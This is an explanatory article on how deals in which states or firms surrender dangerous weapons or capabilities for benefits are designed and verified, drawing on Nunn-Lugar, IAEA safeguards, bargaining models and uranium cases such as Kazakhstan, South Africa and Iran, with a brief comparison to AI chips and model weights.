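# Trading dangerous capabilities for benefits: how voluntary surrender deals are designed and verified

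## What a surrender-for-benefit exchange is

A surrender-for-benefit exchange is a deal in which a state or a firm gives up a dangerous material, weapon or capability in return for money, fuel, technical help, sanctions relief, a security assurance or access to technology. Most experience with these deals comes from nuclear and chemical weapons since the end of the Cold War. Similar deals over the chips and models behind advanced artificial intelligence are mostly still proposals.

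Every such deal has a holder, the state or firm that has the dangerous thing, and a payer, the state, group of states or fund that provides the benefit. The two have to agree on what the holder surrenders and on a baseline, the quantity and date against which they count the surrender. Without a baseline, a holder could build twenty missiles after signing and then collect payment for scrapping them. The offer has a window, the period during which the holder can accept it. The two sides also have to agree on the order of the steps, because whoever delivers first runs the risk that the other side won't. Splitting the deal into tranches, each matching one instalment of surrender with one instalment of benefit, can reduce that risk. A verifier, which can be the payer or an international agency, has to check that the holder did what it promised.

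### The Nunn-Lugar programme

The modern practice began as the Soviet Union collapsed. A failed coup in Moscow in August 1991 raised fears that nobody would keep control of the Soviet nuclear arsenal, according to *The Evolution of Cooperative Threat Reduction* (Congressional Research Service, 2015). Senators Sam Nunn and Richard Lugar attached an amendment to an unrelated arms control bill, which President George H. W. Bush signed that December. The resulting law, *The CFE Treaty Implementation Act* (1991), allowed the U.S. Defense Department to spend up to $400 million to destroy Soviet nuclear, chemical and other weapons, move and guard them until they were destroyed, and establish safeguards against their spread.

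The money came with conditions. Before any of it could go towards destroying weapons, the President had to certify that the recipient was committed to six things:

- investing substantially in the dismantling itself;
- forgoing military modernisation beyond legitimate defence needs, and not replacing the weapons of mass destruction it destroyed;
- keeping the fissile parts of old warheads out of new ones;
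- facilitating American verification of the destruction;
- complying with arms control agreements;
- observing human rights, including the protection of minorities.

The bans on replacement and reuse close an obvious loophole, in which the payer funds the scrapping of old weapons while the holder builds new ones. But the President only had to certify that the holder was committed to these terms, a much weaker condition than making each payment depend on the holder's conduct. The act also called for American technology and technicians wherever feasible, so much of the benefit was meant to reach the holder as equipment and work rather than cash. It allowed for repayment in oil or minerals.

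Spending started slowly. The GAO, the U.S. Congress's auditor, found in *Russian Nuclear Weapons* (1992) that the programme had enough money but officials had not yet assigned most of the $400 million to specific projects. Congress still doubled the ceiling to $800 million, spread over two fiscal years. From 1992 to 1998 the programme received between $300 million and $400 million a year in defence funds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Programs*.

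*Celebrating the 25th Anniversary of the Nunn-Lugar Cooperative Threat Reduction Program* (Defense Threat Reduction Agency, 2016) credits the programme with deactivating more than 7,600 nuclear warheads and destroying more than 3,600 missiles and launchers, 155 bombers, 33 submarines and over 4,000 metric tons of chemical weapons. Ukraine, Kazakhstan and Belarus, which in 1991 were the third, fourth and eighth largest nuclear powers, all became free of nuclear weapons. These figures come from an anniversary press release by the Pentagon agency that runs the programme, and they don't show how much Russia would have scrapped anyway, with its own money or because a treaty required it.

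They also show how much measured progress depends on the baseline. The Defense Threat Reduction Agency's *Nunn–Lugar CTR Scorecard* (2013) puts warhead deactivation at 82 percent, or 7,616 of a targeted 9,265 warheads. Measured against the 13,300 warheads that existed around 1994, the figure is 57 percent. The gap is far wider for chemical agent, where 4,128 metric tons was 75 percent of the programme's target but about a tenth of the original stock.

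Russia ended most of the arrangement itself. According to the Congressional Research Service, by 2012 Russia could pay for the work and no longer wanted American contractors inside sensitive military sites. It let the governing agreement lapse in June 2013, and in late 2014 it refused further help with securing weapons-grade uranium and plutonium. The programme, formally called Cooperative Threat Reduction, continued in other countries and is still a category in the Department of War's *FY2027 Security Cooperation Justification Book*.

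### Arms reduction, seizure and trade

Mutual arms reduction differs from a surrender-for-benefit exchange because both sides give up the same kind of thing. Under the START I treaty of July 1991, the United States and the Soviet Union were each to cut about 5,000 warheads in return for the other's cuts. The two arrangements can cover the same missiles. Pavlov and Rybachenkov, two former Russian officials, point out in *Looking Back* that some Nunn-Lugar money helped Russia carry out reductions that START I already required.

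Seizure and forced disarmament don't need the holder's agreement. United Nations inspectors did much of the dismantling in Iraq before the 2003 invasion, and this was not part of an exchange with Saddam Hussein. The Congressional Research Service notes that threat reduction programmes, by contrast, are designed to work only with the host country's consent.

Ordinary trade is the hardest thing to distinguish from a surrender exchange. Someone who buys oil wants the oil, whereas a payer in a surrender exchange mainly wants the holder to give the thing up, and would usually be almost as satisfied if the holder destroyed it. The American purchase of Russian weapons uranium, agreed in 1993, was both a trade and a surrender exchange, since American power plant operators also wanted the fuel. Pavlov and Rybachenkov call it "essentially a mutually advantageous commercial deal" and contrast it with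 Nunn-Lugar, where one side was the donor and the other the recipient.

### How voluntary the exchange is

An exchange is voluntary if the holder can refuse it. How meaningful that choice is depends on the consequences of refusing and on whether the party offering the benefit set them.

Albania's case is near the voluntary end. Its government asked for American help in destroying chemical weapons that it had newly found, according to *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program*. Mikhail Gorbachev, the Soviet president, also asked for help in 1991, though his country was in economic trouble and badly needed outside money. That trouble put pressure on him, but the payer hadn't created it to get a deal. When Russia later left the program, the main thing it gave up was the assistance, which is decent evidence that its consent had been real.

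A surrender is less clearly voluntary when the benefit is relief from sanctions, because the side offering relief is also imposing the harm. Threats of force make it less voluntary still. In June 2026, a year after American and Israeli airstrikes on Iran's nuclear sites and during talks to end a war, President Trump threatened to send troops to take Iran's enriched uranium if negotiations failed, as Winkie reports in *Iran's nuclear stockpile*. It would be odd to call a surrender on those terms fully voluntary.

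Even here, the holder's cooperation was valuable to the other side. Military planners thought a raid could take hundreds if not thousands of troops, and nuclear experts doubted that the troops could find all the material, let alone remove it safely. A cooperative holder can say where all of it is. Iran could also still refuse particular terms. JNS reports in *Iran's top diplomat sets 'red lines' on uranium stockpile* that the foreign minister has ruled out letting the uranium leave the country. So the category has to include coerced deals, as long as the surrender still depends on the holder's cooperation. A holder that agreed out of fear probably has less reason to disclose what the other side hasn't found, and more reason to start again once the threat fades.

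### Enrichment and down-blending

Many of the cases involve uranium. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the isotope (variant of the element) that most reactors and uranium bombs depend on. Enrichment raises that share. An enrichment plant turns the uranium into a gas and spins it in fast-rotating cylinders called centrifuges, which push the heavier uranium-238 towards the wall and leave the lighter uranium-235 nearer the centre, as the IAEA's *What is Uranium?* (2023) explains. Each pass raises the share only slightly, so thousands of centrifuges work in sequence.

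Below 20 percent uranium-235 the material is low-enriched uranium (LEU), and power reactors usually run on fuel of 4 to 5 percent. At 20 percent or more it is highly enriched uranium (HEU), and weapon designers prefer about 90 percent. The 20 percent line may look arbitrary, but reaching it takes about 90 percent of the effort needed for weapons-grade material, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation. Counting atoms gives a feel for why. In natural uranium, each atom of uranium-235 sits among roughly 138 others. At 20 percent it has 4 companions, so the plant has already stripped out 134 of the 138. (Separation work isn't strictly proportional to atoms removed, but the intuition is right.)

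Down-blending reverses enrichment by mixing HEU with uranium of low enrichment to make LEU. The first batch that Russia made for the American purchase, in 1995, turned about 6 metric tons of HEU into 186 tons of LEU. If the HEU was 90 percent uranium-235, it contained 5.4 tons of the isotope. The 180 tons of blending material, at the 1.5 percent uranium-235 that Pavlov and Rybachenkov give, added 2.7 tons. The LEU would then have contained 8.1 tons of uranium-235, or about 4.4 percent, which is an ordinary level for reactor fuel.

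Pavlov and Rybachenkov describe the whole programme as irreversible disarmament. That is true of the fuel that American reactors have burned. Down-blending itself is easier to reverse, because anyone with centrifuges can enrich LEU again, and by the same atom count, uranium at 4.4 percent is already most of the way to weapons grade. This matters for Iran, where an interim accord of June 2026 makes on-site down-blending the minimum, according to the text released by American officials and reported by Today.Az in *US-Iran interim accord links nuclear curbs to economic revival* (2026).

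### Stocks, production and knowledge

Warheads, highly enriched uranium (HEU) and chemical agent are stocks. They are the easiest things to trade because people can count, move and destroy them while someone watches. But a deal that removes the stock and leaves the factory mostly just delays the threat, because the factory can make more.

Giving up a means of production, such as a centrifuge plant, takes longer, and a payer should know what it is paying for, because "closed" can mean very different things. The IAEA's safeguards glossary distinguishes three conditions. A shut-down plant has stopped operating but still contains nuclear material and could restart quickly. A closed-down plant has stopped permanently and its nuclear material has been removed. In a decommissioned plant, the essential equipment has also been removed or no longer works.

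People cannot give up what they know, so payers have instead bought substitutes, chiefly civilian work for the people with the knowledge. The United States funded such programmes for weapons scientists in the former Soviet Union, Iraq and Libya. Under the plan for the uranium purchase, Russian plants would do the down-blending, partly to keep as many Russian nuclear workers as possible in their jobs. A country can retain considerable know-how after its stock is gone. Scott Roecker, who once headed the American office that removes nuclear material from other countries, told Winkie that even Iran's uranium enriched to 5 percent may have to be removed, because Iran has learned to build advanced centrifuges.

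Artificial intelligence has versions of all three. AI chips are specialised processors that do many calculations in parallel, and developers use thousands of them to train and run models. Analysts count different kinds of chips in H100-equivalents, where one unit is the computing power of a single Nvidia H100 chip. Chips are a stock, though they are much easier to hide than missiles, and the factories that make them are the means of production. Model weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. They are more like knowledge than warheads in one respect, because anyone with access to the file that stores them can copy it, and deleting one copy doesn't prove that no others exist.

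### What the IAEA does

In nuclear cases, the verifier is usually the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose checks are called safeguards. The IAEA's *Safeguards explained* defines these as technical measures for verifying that states do not misuse nuclear facilities or divert material from peaceful purposes. According to the IAEA's *Safeguards Basics*, a state declares what nuclear material it has, how much and where, and the agency independently verifies the declaration. Inspectors compare records, measure material, take environmental samples, attach seals and install cameras.

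The IAEA defines a "significant quantity" as the approximate amount of nuclear material from which it cannot rule out that someone could make a bomb. For highly enriched uranium, this is 25 kilograms of contained uranium-235. Iran's 440 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60 percent contain about 264 kilograms of uranium-235, or about 10.6 significant quantities, which is consistent with the inspectors' estimate of ten weapons.

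Inspectors check whether a declaration is correct, meaning that the declared items are there in the stated amounts, and whether it is complete, meaning that the holder declared everything it had. Completeness is much harder to establish. An extra agreement, the Additional Protocol, gives inspectors wider access to information and sites so that they can look for undeclared activity. In 2024, 137 states had both this protocol and a comprehensive safeguards agreement in force. The agency concluded that all nuclear material remained in peaceful use for only 75 of them, according to Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024*. For 61 others, it could conclude this only about the declared material. The agency also cannot force a state to admit inspectors, and Iran shut them out in July 2025.

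For chemical weapons, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) does the comparable job.

### The main cases

| Holder | What it gave up | Benefit | Years | Outcome | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ukraine, Kazakhstan, Belarus | Soviet nuclear weapons on their territory | American money and technical help, among other things | 1990s | All three free of nuclear weapons | Defense Threat Reduction Agency |
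| Russia | Missiles, bombers, submarines, chemical agent | American money, equipment and technical help | 1992–2014 | Large reductions; Russia ended most cooperation before the programme met all its targets | Congressional Research Service |
| Russia | 500 metric tons of weapons HEU, down-blended to LEU | Payment for reactor fuel | 1993–2013 | Completed; Russia declined to extend it | Pavlov and Rybachenkov |
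| Albania | Chemical weapons | American help with destruction | 2004–2007 | Albania announced complete destruction in July 2007 | *History of the Nunn-Lugar Program* |
| Libya | Chemical weapons | Help with destruction | From 2004 | Unfinished when the regime fell in 2011; the new government agreed to complete it with the OPCW | Congressional Research Service |
| Syria | Chemical weapons | Technical and financial help with destruction | From 2013 | Destruction took place outside Syria, under international supervision | Congressional Research Service |
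| Iran | Enriched uranium, sent to Russia | Sanctions relief | From 2015 | The deal broke down; by June 2025 Iran had 440 kg at 60 percent | Winkie |
| Iran | Down-blending of its enriched uranium, as a minimum | Oil exports; talks on a $300 billion reconstruction fund | 2026 | Interim accord, with the method still to be negotiated | Today.Az |

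## When states and firms accept an offer

A holder has reason to accept an offer if it expects to be at least as well off after the surrender as before. The condition fits on one line:

pB ≥ V − K + L

B is the benefit that the payer promises, and p is the holder's estimate of the chance of receiving it. V is the value of keeping the capability, which can include protection, income, prestige and use in bargaining. K is the cost of keeping it, such as guarding a store or living under sanctions. L is the loss from being weaker afterwards, such as getting worse terms in later disputes. The payer should offer at most D − M, where D is the harm that the surrender prevents and M is the cost of monitoring it.

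Suppose V is 10, K is 4 and L is 1, in any common unit. The holder then loses 7 by surrendering. If it is 70 percent sure of being paid, it needs a promise of 10, because 0.7 × 10 = 7. If D − M is 12, any price from 10 to 12 suits both sides. If the holder is only 50 percent sure and nothing else changes, it needs a promise of 14, which is more than 12, so there is no deal. A deal is possible only if the holder is at least 7/12, or about 58 percent, sure of being paid. Distrust also hurts an honest payer, which at 50 percent trust would hand over all of B while the holder values the promise at half of that. So making a promise more believable may be cheaper than making it bigger.

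K should include only the costs that would stop if the holder surrendered the capability. Sanctions over a rigged election don't push a government to give up its uranium unless the payer offers to lift them in return. A threat to bomb the stockpile does raise K, so a holder with no real choice can pass the test. The test helps to predict whether a holder will accept, but it doesn't show whether the acceptance was voluntary.

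### Why the ability to build earns concessions

Part of V comes from whoever makes the offer. If other states will make concessions to stop a state from building a weapon, the ability to build one is valuable even if the state never does. But it isn't obvious that such a bargain can last, since the state could take the concessions and build the weapon anyway.

*The Theory of Butter-for-Bombs Agreements* (Spaniel 2019) models these deals as a bargaining game with no fixed end. A "rising" state can build nuclear weapons at a cost, and a "declining" state would lose bargaining power if it did. In the model, if the declining state can credibly threaten a preventive war, or if building costs too much, the rising state doesn't build and gets no concessions. Between these two cases, the declining state offers concessions immediately and the rising state accepts them.

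An example with invented numbers shows why the middle case works. Suppose the two states divide 100 units a year. The rising state can get 30 without weapons and 50 with them. Building the weapons takes a year and costs 90 units. Both states value next year's units at 90 percent of this year's, so an income of 1 unit a year forever is worth 10 units today. Assume also that a preventive war would cost the declining state more than it gained.

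If the declining state concedes nothing, the rising state can stay unarmed and collect 30 a year, which is worth 300 today. If it builds instead, it gets 30 this year, spends 90, and gets 50 a year from next year on, which is worth 450 today. Building is worth 390 overall, more than the 300 from staying unarmed, so it builds. The declining state then gets 70 this year and 50 a year afterwards, worth 520 today.

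If the declining state offers 40 a year for as long as the rising state doesn't build, accepting the offer forever is worth 400 to the rising state. Taking one payment and building anyway is worth 40 − 90 + 450, which is also 400, so the rising state gains nothing by cheating. The declining state keeps 60 a year, worth 600. Compared with what they would get if the rising state built, the rising state gains 10 and the declining state gains 80. The total gain of 90 equals the construction cost that the deal avoids, and is the surplus that the two states share in Spaniel's model.

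Each state has a reason to keep the deal. The rising state would lose the payments if it built the weapons, and the declining state knows that the rising state will build them if the payments stop. Duck of Minerva's *Explaining Butter for Bombs Agreements* (2012), a political scientist's account of an early version of the model, points out that the compensation is mutual, because the declining state benefits from every year the rising state holds back.

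I suspect most people would be surprised by how the cost of building affects the result, so the example is worth repeating at other costs.

| Cost of building | Yearly share needed to prevent building | What happens | Worth to rising state | Worth to declining state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 48.3 | No offer; the rising state builds | 465 | 520 |
| 27 | 47 | Deal | 470 | 530 |
| 90 | 40 | Deal | 400 | 600 |
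| 180 | 30 | No extra payment needed | 300 | 700 |

When building weapons is very cheap, the rising state demands nearly as much as it would get with them, and the declining state would rather have one more good year and then live with an armed rival than agree. Raising the cost of building from 15 to 27 makes a deal possible and leaves both sides better off. Spaniel (2016), in *Bargaining Over the Bomb*, finds more generally that international efforts to make nuclear weapons more expensive often benefit even the states that might have built them.

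The same work gives two reasons why states sometimes build anyway. The first is that the payer may not know how able the other state is to build, or what it has already done, so its best offer may be low enough that some states turn it down. The second is a bigger problem for surrender deals. A state that expects to lose its ability to build also expects the payments to stop, because the payer will no longer have anything to fear.

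If the rising state in the example permanently gives up its ability to build in return for 40 a year, the declining state can go back to 30 after the first year. The rising state then ends up with 310 when it could have had 390. A lump sum of between 90 and 180, paid at the moment of surrender, would solve this and leave both sides better off than if the rising state builds. But a payer that hands over the lump sum before the surrender is complete takes on the risk. So the more thorough the surrender, the less the holder can rely on Spaniel's mechanism for future payments, and the more it needs another way to hold the payer to its word. Ukraine and Libya are usually cited as warnings about surrendering without one.

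Timing may also matter. *Give peace a (second) chance* (2018) presents a theory in which such deals are most likely either early, while the programme is rudimentary, or late, when others believe it is close to success. A late deal is credible because breaking it would bring immediate conflict. The theory also holds that no deal is possible unless costly conflict would happen without one. This condition is stricter than the acceptance test and makes purely friendly purchases hard to explain. Kazakhstan, discussed below, doesn't seem to fit the theory well.

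### Handing over bargaining power

In Spaniel's stable deals, the rising state keeps its ability to build. A holder that surrenders its capability instead gives up the source of its bargaining power, and may then face a second demand it is too weak to refuse.

*Bargaining Over Objects that Influence Future Bargaining Power* (James Fearon, 1996) models two states that repeatedly divide territory. One state demands a division, and the other accepts or fights. Whoever holds more land has better odds in the next war. The state facing a demand therefore compares the value of fighting now with the value of this year's smaller share plus the discounted value of fighting next year from a weaker position.

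Suppose all the land is worth 1 a year, or 10 in total at the same discount rate as before. A state has a 40 percent chance of winning a war that would cost it 0.5, so fighting now is worth 4 − 0.5 = 3.5. Its rival demands a strip of land that would leave it with 45 percent of the territory and cut its chance of winning to 39 percent. Conceding gives it 0.45 this year, plus 0.9 × (3.9 − 0.5) = 3.06 for the future. The total is 3.51, slightly more than fighting is worth, so it concedes. But if the strip contains a mountain pass, and losing the pass would cut its chance of winning to 20 percent, conceding is worth only 0.45 + 0.9 × (2 − 0.5) = 1.80, so it fights.

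Fearon proves that war never happens in his basic model if land is infinitely divisible, the odds of winning change smoothly with the land each state holds, and neither state is risk-seeking. Instead, one state takes land in slices, each just small enough that the other prefers giving it up to fighting. Which state gains land, and how much, depends on how strongly land converts into military power. If small gains in land bring large gains in strength, the larger state tends to be the one taking land, and the smaller one can lose all or nearly all of its territory. A much smaller state can gain land from its larger neighbour if small gains in land add only a little strength, and the transfers then tend to stop at a fairly even division.

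A sudden shift in power can break the deal, even though both sides would do better if the state that gained power could promise not to exploit it. Patience makes this problem worse, because the more a state cares about the future, the less it will concede at any one time. A very patient state may fight rather than give up even a small piece that can't be divided further.

This argument about L in the acceptance test suggests that surrender in small tranches works well when each tranche weakens the holder only slightly, but a good deal of nuclear material doesn't meet that condition. The IAEA's yardstick is 25 kilograms of uranium-235 per possible bomb, so a state with 100 kilograms can give up 25 and still have enough for about three. Giving up the last 25 takes it from one bomb to none. We should therefore expect holders to accept little for the early tranches and to stall, or demand far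 more, near the end.

A reasonable reply is that the two sides can bargain over the jump in power that prevents agreement. The state that would gain the mountain pass could agree to keep its army out of it. In a surrender deal, the payer could pull back troops from the holder's border, which lowers L directly and might do more than a larger payment. Because troops can return, this works only to the extent that the payer's concession is hard to reverse.

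### Whether paying one holder invites others

A common objection to these deals is that they reward bad behaviour. If one state gets paid for giving up a weapons programme, others may start programmes to get paid.

Benson and Wen (2010), in *A Bargaining Model of Nuclear Weapons Development and Disarmament*, show that the simplest version of this plan, arming for certain purely to sell the weapons, isn't an equilibrium. In their model, a government decides in secret whether to arm. A stronger government, which can't see the decision, may then attack or offer a payment for verified disarmament. If the stronger government were sure to pay, the other would do better to save the cost of arming and accept the payment anyway, since an unarmed government takes any offer. But if the other government never arms, the stronger one has nothing to pay for and offers nothing. Payments appear only when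 the payer is unsure whether the other side has armed.

That is somewhat reassuring, but it shifts the worry from open extortion to ambiguity, because a state that keeps others guessing about whether it has the capability can still get paid. The model also includes only one payer and one possible holder, whereas the objection is mostly about a third country that sees what the holder received.

A payer can include the deal's effect on onlookers when it calculates its ceiling. In the earlier deal, the ceiling was 12 and the holder needed 10. If the payer sees a 25 percent chance that the deal will draw out one more holder, at a further cost of 10, it should subtract 2.5. That lowers the ceiling to 9.5, and the deal is no longer worth making. Setting the baseline date in the past reduces this expected cost, because a holder that acquires the capability after that date has nothing eligible to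 sell.

There is little evidence on how these deals affect onlookers. *The Right Tool for the Job* (Petrovics, 2021) cites research suggesting that sanctions deter countries still considering a programme, even where they fail against the sanctioned country. If so, replacing sanctions with payments could weaken that deterrence. A deal can also set a precedent that helps the payer. According to the Center for Public Integrity's *South Africa rebuffs repeated U.S. demands that it relinquish its nuclear explosives*, Washington wanted South Africa's uranium partly because agreement by a leading developing country could set a valuable example.

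### Four attempts to remove uranium

Nobody can measure V directly, and inferring it from the holder's decision (low if it accepted, high if it refused) would make the test circular. Real cases are therefore more informative when there is separate evidence of what the material was worth to the holder.

The National Security Archive (2014) describes a store of highly enriched uranium in Kazakhstan, left over from an abandoned Soviet submarine project. According to ADST's *Eliminating Kazakhstan's Nuclear Secret*, which is based on the recollections of the American diplomat Janet Bogue, the country's science minister told one of her colleagues about it on a ski trip. There were 581 kilograms of it, and the Kazakhs wanted the Americans "to box it up and take it away."

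Kazakhstan had renounced nuclear weapons by joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty and was bringing its nuclear material under IAEA rules. Its large store of bomb-grade uranium was an embarrassment and a theft risk, and there was no submarine left to use it in. V was therefore close to zero and K was substantial. L was probably small, because Kazakhstan was on good terms with the payer. V − K + L may well have been negative, in which case Kazakhstan would have been better off giving the uranium away.

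Kazakhstan did get something in return for its uranium, as PBS Frontline's *Project Sapphire* describes the American operation as a purchase of enough material for twenty-five Hiroshima-type bombs. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Ulba Metallurgical Plant* reports that the uranium went to a plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, on 21 November 1994, with Russia's full knowledge. It later became low-enriched fuel under IAEA safeguards. The Astana Times' *Project Sapphire* reports that the United States and Kazakhstan have since removed or down-blended another 210 kilograms.

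ADST's *Operation Sapphire* (2020) says that Kazakhstan was flexible and eager, and that the United States, the payer, caused the delay, to the frustration of American diplomats on the spot. An offer can easily satisfy the holder and still stall in the payer's bureaucracy. Because Kazakhstan was eager to make the deal, we can learn little from this case about whether payment can change the mind of a holder that wants to keep what it has.

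South Africa is a better test of that. The apartheid government built a small nuclear arsenal and then took it apart around 1990, but kept the uranium. About 220 kilograms remained at Pelindaba, a research centre near Pretoria, where two teams of armed raiders broke in one night in 2007. American officials thought the raiders were after the uranium, while South African officials called the break-in a bungled burglary.

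In August 2011, President Obama wrote to President Zuma and proposed turning the material into harmless reactor fuel with American help. He offered to publicise the agreement at a summit the following year. Zuma refused. In 2013 Obama made a different, smaller request, for the weapons-usable uranium still inside old reactor fuel. In exchange, South Africa would get 350 kilograms of fresh fuel unsuitable for weapons, worth $5 million. Technical experts held preliminary talks, but Zuma never accepted, according to the Center for Public Integrity.

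The commercial reasons for refusing were weaker than South African officials made them sound. South Africa had used the uranium to make medical isotopes, a business that brought in $85 million a year, but it had since begun making them with low-enriched uranium. American officials and experts estimated that it still used about 7.5 kilograms of the material a year, so the stock would have lasted nearly thirty years. South African officials also hoped someone would find a new commercial use for it.

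The political reasons seem to have mattered more. South African diplomats objected that states with thousands of nuclear weapons were lecturing a state with none. Some privately told the American ambassador that the pressure came from a belief that Africans couldn't be trusted with nuclear material. Others valued the standing of a country that, like Japan, could build a bomb but hasn't. The government also insisted on its right to enrich more uranium in future. Xolisa Mabhongo, a former ambassador to the IAEA, said he didn't think any incentive would work: "It's our property." IOL's *Uranium stockpile will stay in country* reports that the foreign minister was just as firm in public.

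V was high, mostly for reasons unrelated to money. K was low, because South Africa faced no sanctions over the uranium and didn't accept that the uranium was at risk. Fuel worth $5 million changed neither. The offers may even have made things worse, since each new request for the material confirmed that it gave South Africa standing. That doesn't prove Mabhongo right that no offer would have worked. The United States never offered to recognise a right to enrich or to speed up its own disarmament, and it had strong reasons not to. If South Africa would have given up the uranium only for those concessions, it wanted more than the United States was willing to give.

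Belarus agreed to give up its highly enriched uranium and later changed its mind. In April 2010 President Lukashenko had said that Belarus would keep its stocks, but by the end of November about 85 kilograms had been removed. On 1 December the Belarusian and American foreign ministers announced that Belarus intended to eliminate the rest before a nuclear security summit in 2012.

The *Joint Statement by Secretary of State Clinton and Foreign Minister Martynov*, published by Belarus's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, lists modest benefits. The United States would give technical and financial help with removing the uranium and supported Belarus's plan for a first nuclear power plant, while South Korea intended to invite Belarus to the summit. An agreement with Russia that October had already covered the return of the uranium in exchange for low-enriched fuel, according to *Belarus Agrees to Remove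 All HEU* from the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. The joint statement also called respect for human rights "central to improving bilateral relations" and expressed hope that the presidential election later that month would meet international standards.

After the election Lukashenko cracked down on his opponents, and the United States imposed sanctions. When Washington added four state companies to its sanctions list in August 2011, Belarus froze the uranium project, as reported in AFP's *Belarus suspends US nuclear deal over sanctions* (2011). Belarus said it would ship the remaining uranium only after the sanctions ended. Pomper (2011), in *Bringing Belarus Back to the Table*, put the remaining uranium at nearly 100 kilograms, including 40 enriched to 90 percent.

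American officials understandably wanted to treat the uranium and the sanctions as separate matters, since linking them would have meant exchanging human rights policy for uranium. But this meant the sanctions added nothing to K, because Belarus would still have faced them after handing over all its uranium. They reduced B, because much of what Belarus stood to gain was a better relationship with Washington. They also increased V, because Belarus might now be able to use the uranium to get the sanctions lifted. Both changes made keeping the uranium more attractive, and the assistance on offer did little to offset them because it was for the cost of removal.

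The material removed from Venezuela was small in quantity and nearly useless. NNSA (2026), the American agency that carries out such removals, announced on 8 May that it had taken 13.5 kilograms of uranium from a research reactor that finished its work in 1991. The International Panel on Fissile Materials' *HEU removed from Venezuela* (2026) reports that the uranium was in spent fuel, came originally from Britain, and was enriched to just above 20 percent. It would therefore have contained about 2.7 kilograms of uranium-235, around a ninth of the IAEA's threshold for a bomb. A British ship carried the uranium to the United States, where a plant will turn it into new reactor fuel.

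It is unclear whether Venezuela gave up its uranium voluntarily. The United States attacked the country and captured President Maduro in January 2026, according to The Financial News' *U.S. Removes Highly Enriched Uranium from Venezuela* (2026). The American energy secretary first discussed the removal during a visit in February, with a government headed by an interim president. The United States had just shown that it could use force against a Venezuelan government it opposed. The Venezuelan military protected the convoy and Venezuelan scientists helped with the packing, but their cooperation is weak evidence that their government felt free to refuse.

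On the other hand, Venezuela might well have agreed anyway. The uranium had been surplus for 35 years, and the United States had already removed 56 spent fuel assemblies of American origin in 1998 and 1999 without a war. NNSA mentions no payment, only future cooperation. With V near zero, a request alone could have been enough, so I wouldn't use Venezuela as evidence that force makes holders give up things they value. The case does suggest that a removal can go quickly when nobody objects, since the team took the uranium out less than six weeks after first visiting the site.

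### Statistical studies of inducements

Cases like these are few and easy to choose selectively. Political scientists have also looked for patterns across all the states that have worked on nuclear weapons.

Since 1945, nearly three times as many states have stopped nuclear weapons activity as have kept their programmes, according to Rupal Mehta's dissertation, *Deproliferation Dynamics*. Mehta's *Delaying Doomsday* uses statistics and case studies to examine which policies persuaded them to stop. The main finding is that states are most likely to give up a programme when others threaten sanctions and also offer rewards that let leaders save face, especially if military force remains possible. In the acceptance test, the threat raises K and the reward supplies B. The finding about saving face fits South Africa quite well, because the offers had little effect on a government that saw giving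 up the uranium as a humiliation.

Spaniel makes a broader claim from a similar count. More than five times as many states could develop nuclear weapons as have done so, and he attributes the difference to agreements. The count fits his model, but many capable states may never have wanted the weapons.

Petrovics reaches a different conclusion about pressure. Petrovics tracks weapons-seeking states year by year from 1945 to 2012 and records whether each one reduced or expanded its plants for enriching uranium or extracting plutonium in the year after it faced a given policy. Judging by the raw frequencies, lasting cooperation appears to work well, while sanctions and simple aid appear to work poorly.

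| Policy in the previous year | Reduced plants, without the policy | Reduced plants, with it | Expanded plants, without the policy | Expanded plants, with it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Civil nuclear cooperation agreement | 5.1% | 12.2% | 14.1% | 15.5% |
| Limited defence agreement | 6.3% | 13.7% | 14.9% | 14.1% |
| Foreign aid | 9.2% | 5.9% | 15.7% | 12.7% |
| Nuclear sanctions | 9.1% | 6.3% | 14.4% | 16.4% |
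| Military threat | 8.1% | 7.7% | 14.4% | 23.1% |

Petrovics argues that enduring commitments reassure a state about its security, whereas one-off payments only give it money. This agrees with Spaniel's emphasis on continuing payments. But most of the pattern disappears in regressions that account for several policies at once. Nuclear cooperation agreements are still associated with about 1.8 times the odds of a reduction, while defence agreements, aid, sanctions and military threats have no statistically significant effect on reductions. The table's figure for military threats is based on only 26 country-years, six of which saw an expansion.

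Actual military disputes have the largest significant effect on reductions. They are associated with odds of a reduction about 2.8 times as high, but also with odds of an expansion about 1.9 times as high. So force looks like a gamble, roughly as Petrovics describes it, but these results don't support the simpler conclusion that cooperation works and coercion doesn't.

Using these numbers to design a surrender deal raises deeper problems. Closing an enrichment plant falls far short of disarming. In Petrovics's appendix, the five recognised nuclear powers account for 58 of the 103 country-years with a reduction, and the United States alone accounts for 19. Nobody paid the United States to disarm in those years. To the extent that the main sample also includes these cases, the results partly describe rich nuclear states closing plants they no longer needed. Governments also tend to sign nuclear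 cooperation agreements with countries they already trust, and those countries may have been more likely to cut back even without an agreement.

The benefit can also increase the danger. *The Nuclear Marketplace and Grand Strategy*, a statistical study of civilian nuclear assistance, finds that states receiving it are more likely to acquire nuclear bombs. The two findings could both be true if assistance builds expertise in general while cooperation agreements, with their inspections, help restrain states that already have a programme. Petrovics and Mehta could also both be right, because Mehta's claim is about threats and rewards together, whereas Petrovics estimates the effect of each policy separately, and they measure different outcomes.

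I think the statistics make it moderately likely that benefits help, and somewhat likely that lasting benefits help more than one-off payments. They don't give a usable estimate of how large a benefit has to be.

### The firm's version

For a firm, V is mostly the profit it expects from the product or technology. K is the part of that profit it expects to lose to regulation anyway, plus any compliance costs. L is the damage to its competitive position. A firm that acts in its owners' interests accepts if the payment, weighted by the chance of receiving it, covers the net loss from giving up the product or technology.

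Suppose a firm expects $100 million in profit from a dangerous product and thinks there is a 40 percent chance of a ban without compensation, which is an expected loss of $40 million. If giving up the product would also cost it $12 million of business elsewhere, and it is 90 percent sure of being paid, the smallest offer it would accept is (100 − 40 + 12) / 0.9, or $80 million. If the chance of a ban rises to 70 percent, that falls to about $47 million. A credible threat of regulation can therefore greatly reduce what a payer has to offer.

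However, the offer can make the threat of a ban less credible. If the firm takes it as a sign that the government would rather pay than legislate, the firm may lower its estimate of the chance of a ban to 10 percent, which would raise its price to about $113 million. A government that wants to buy firms out cheaply has to keep the legislation moving while it negotiates.

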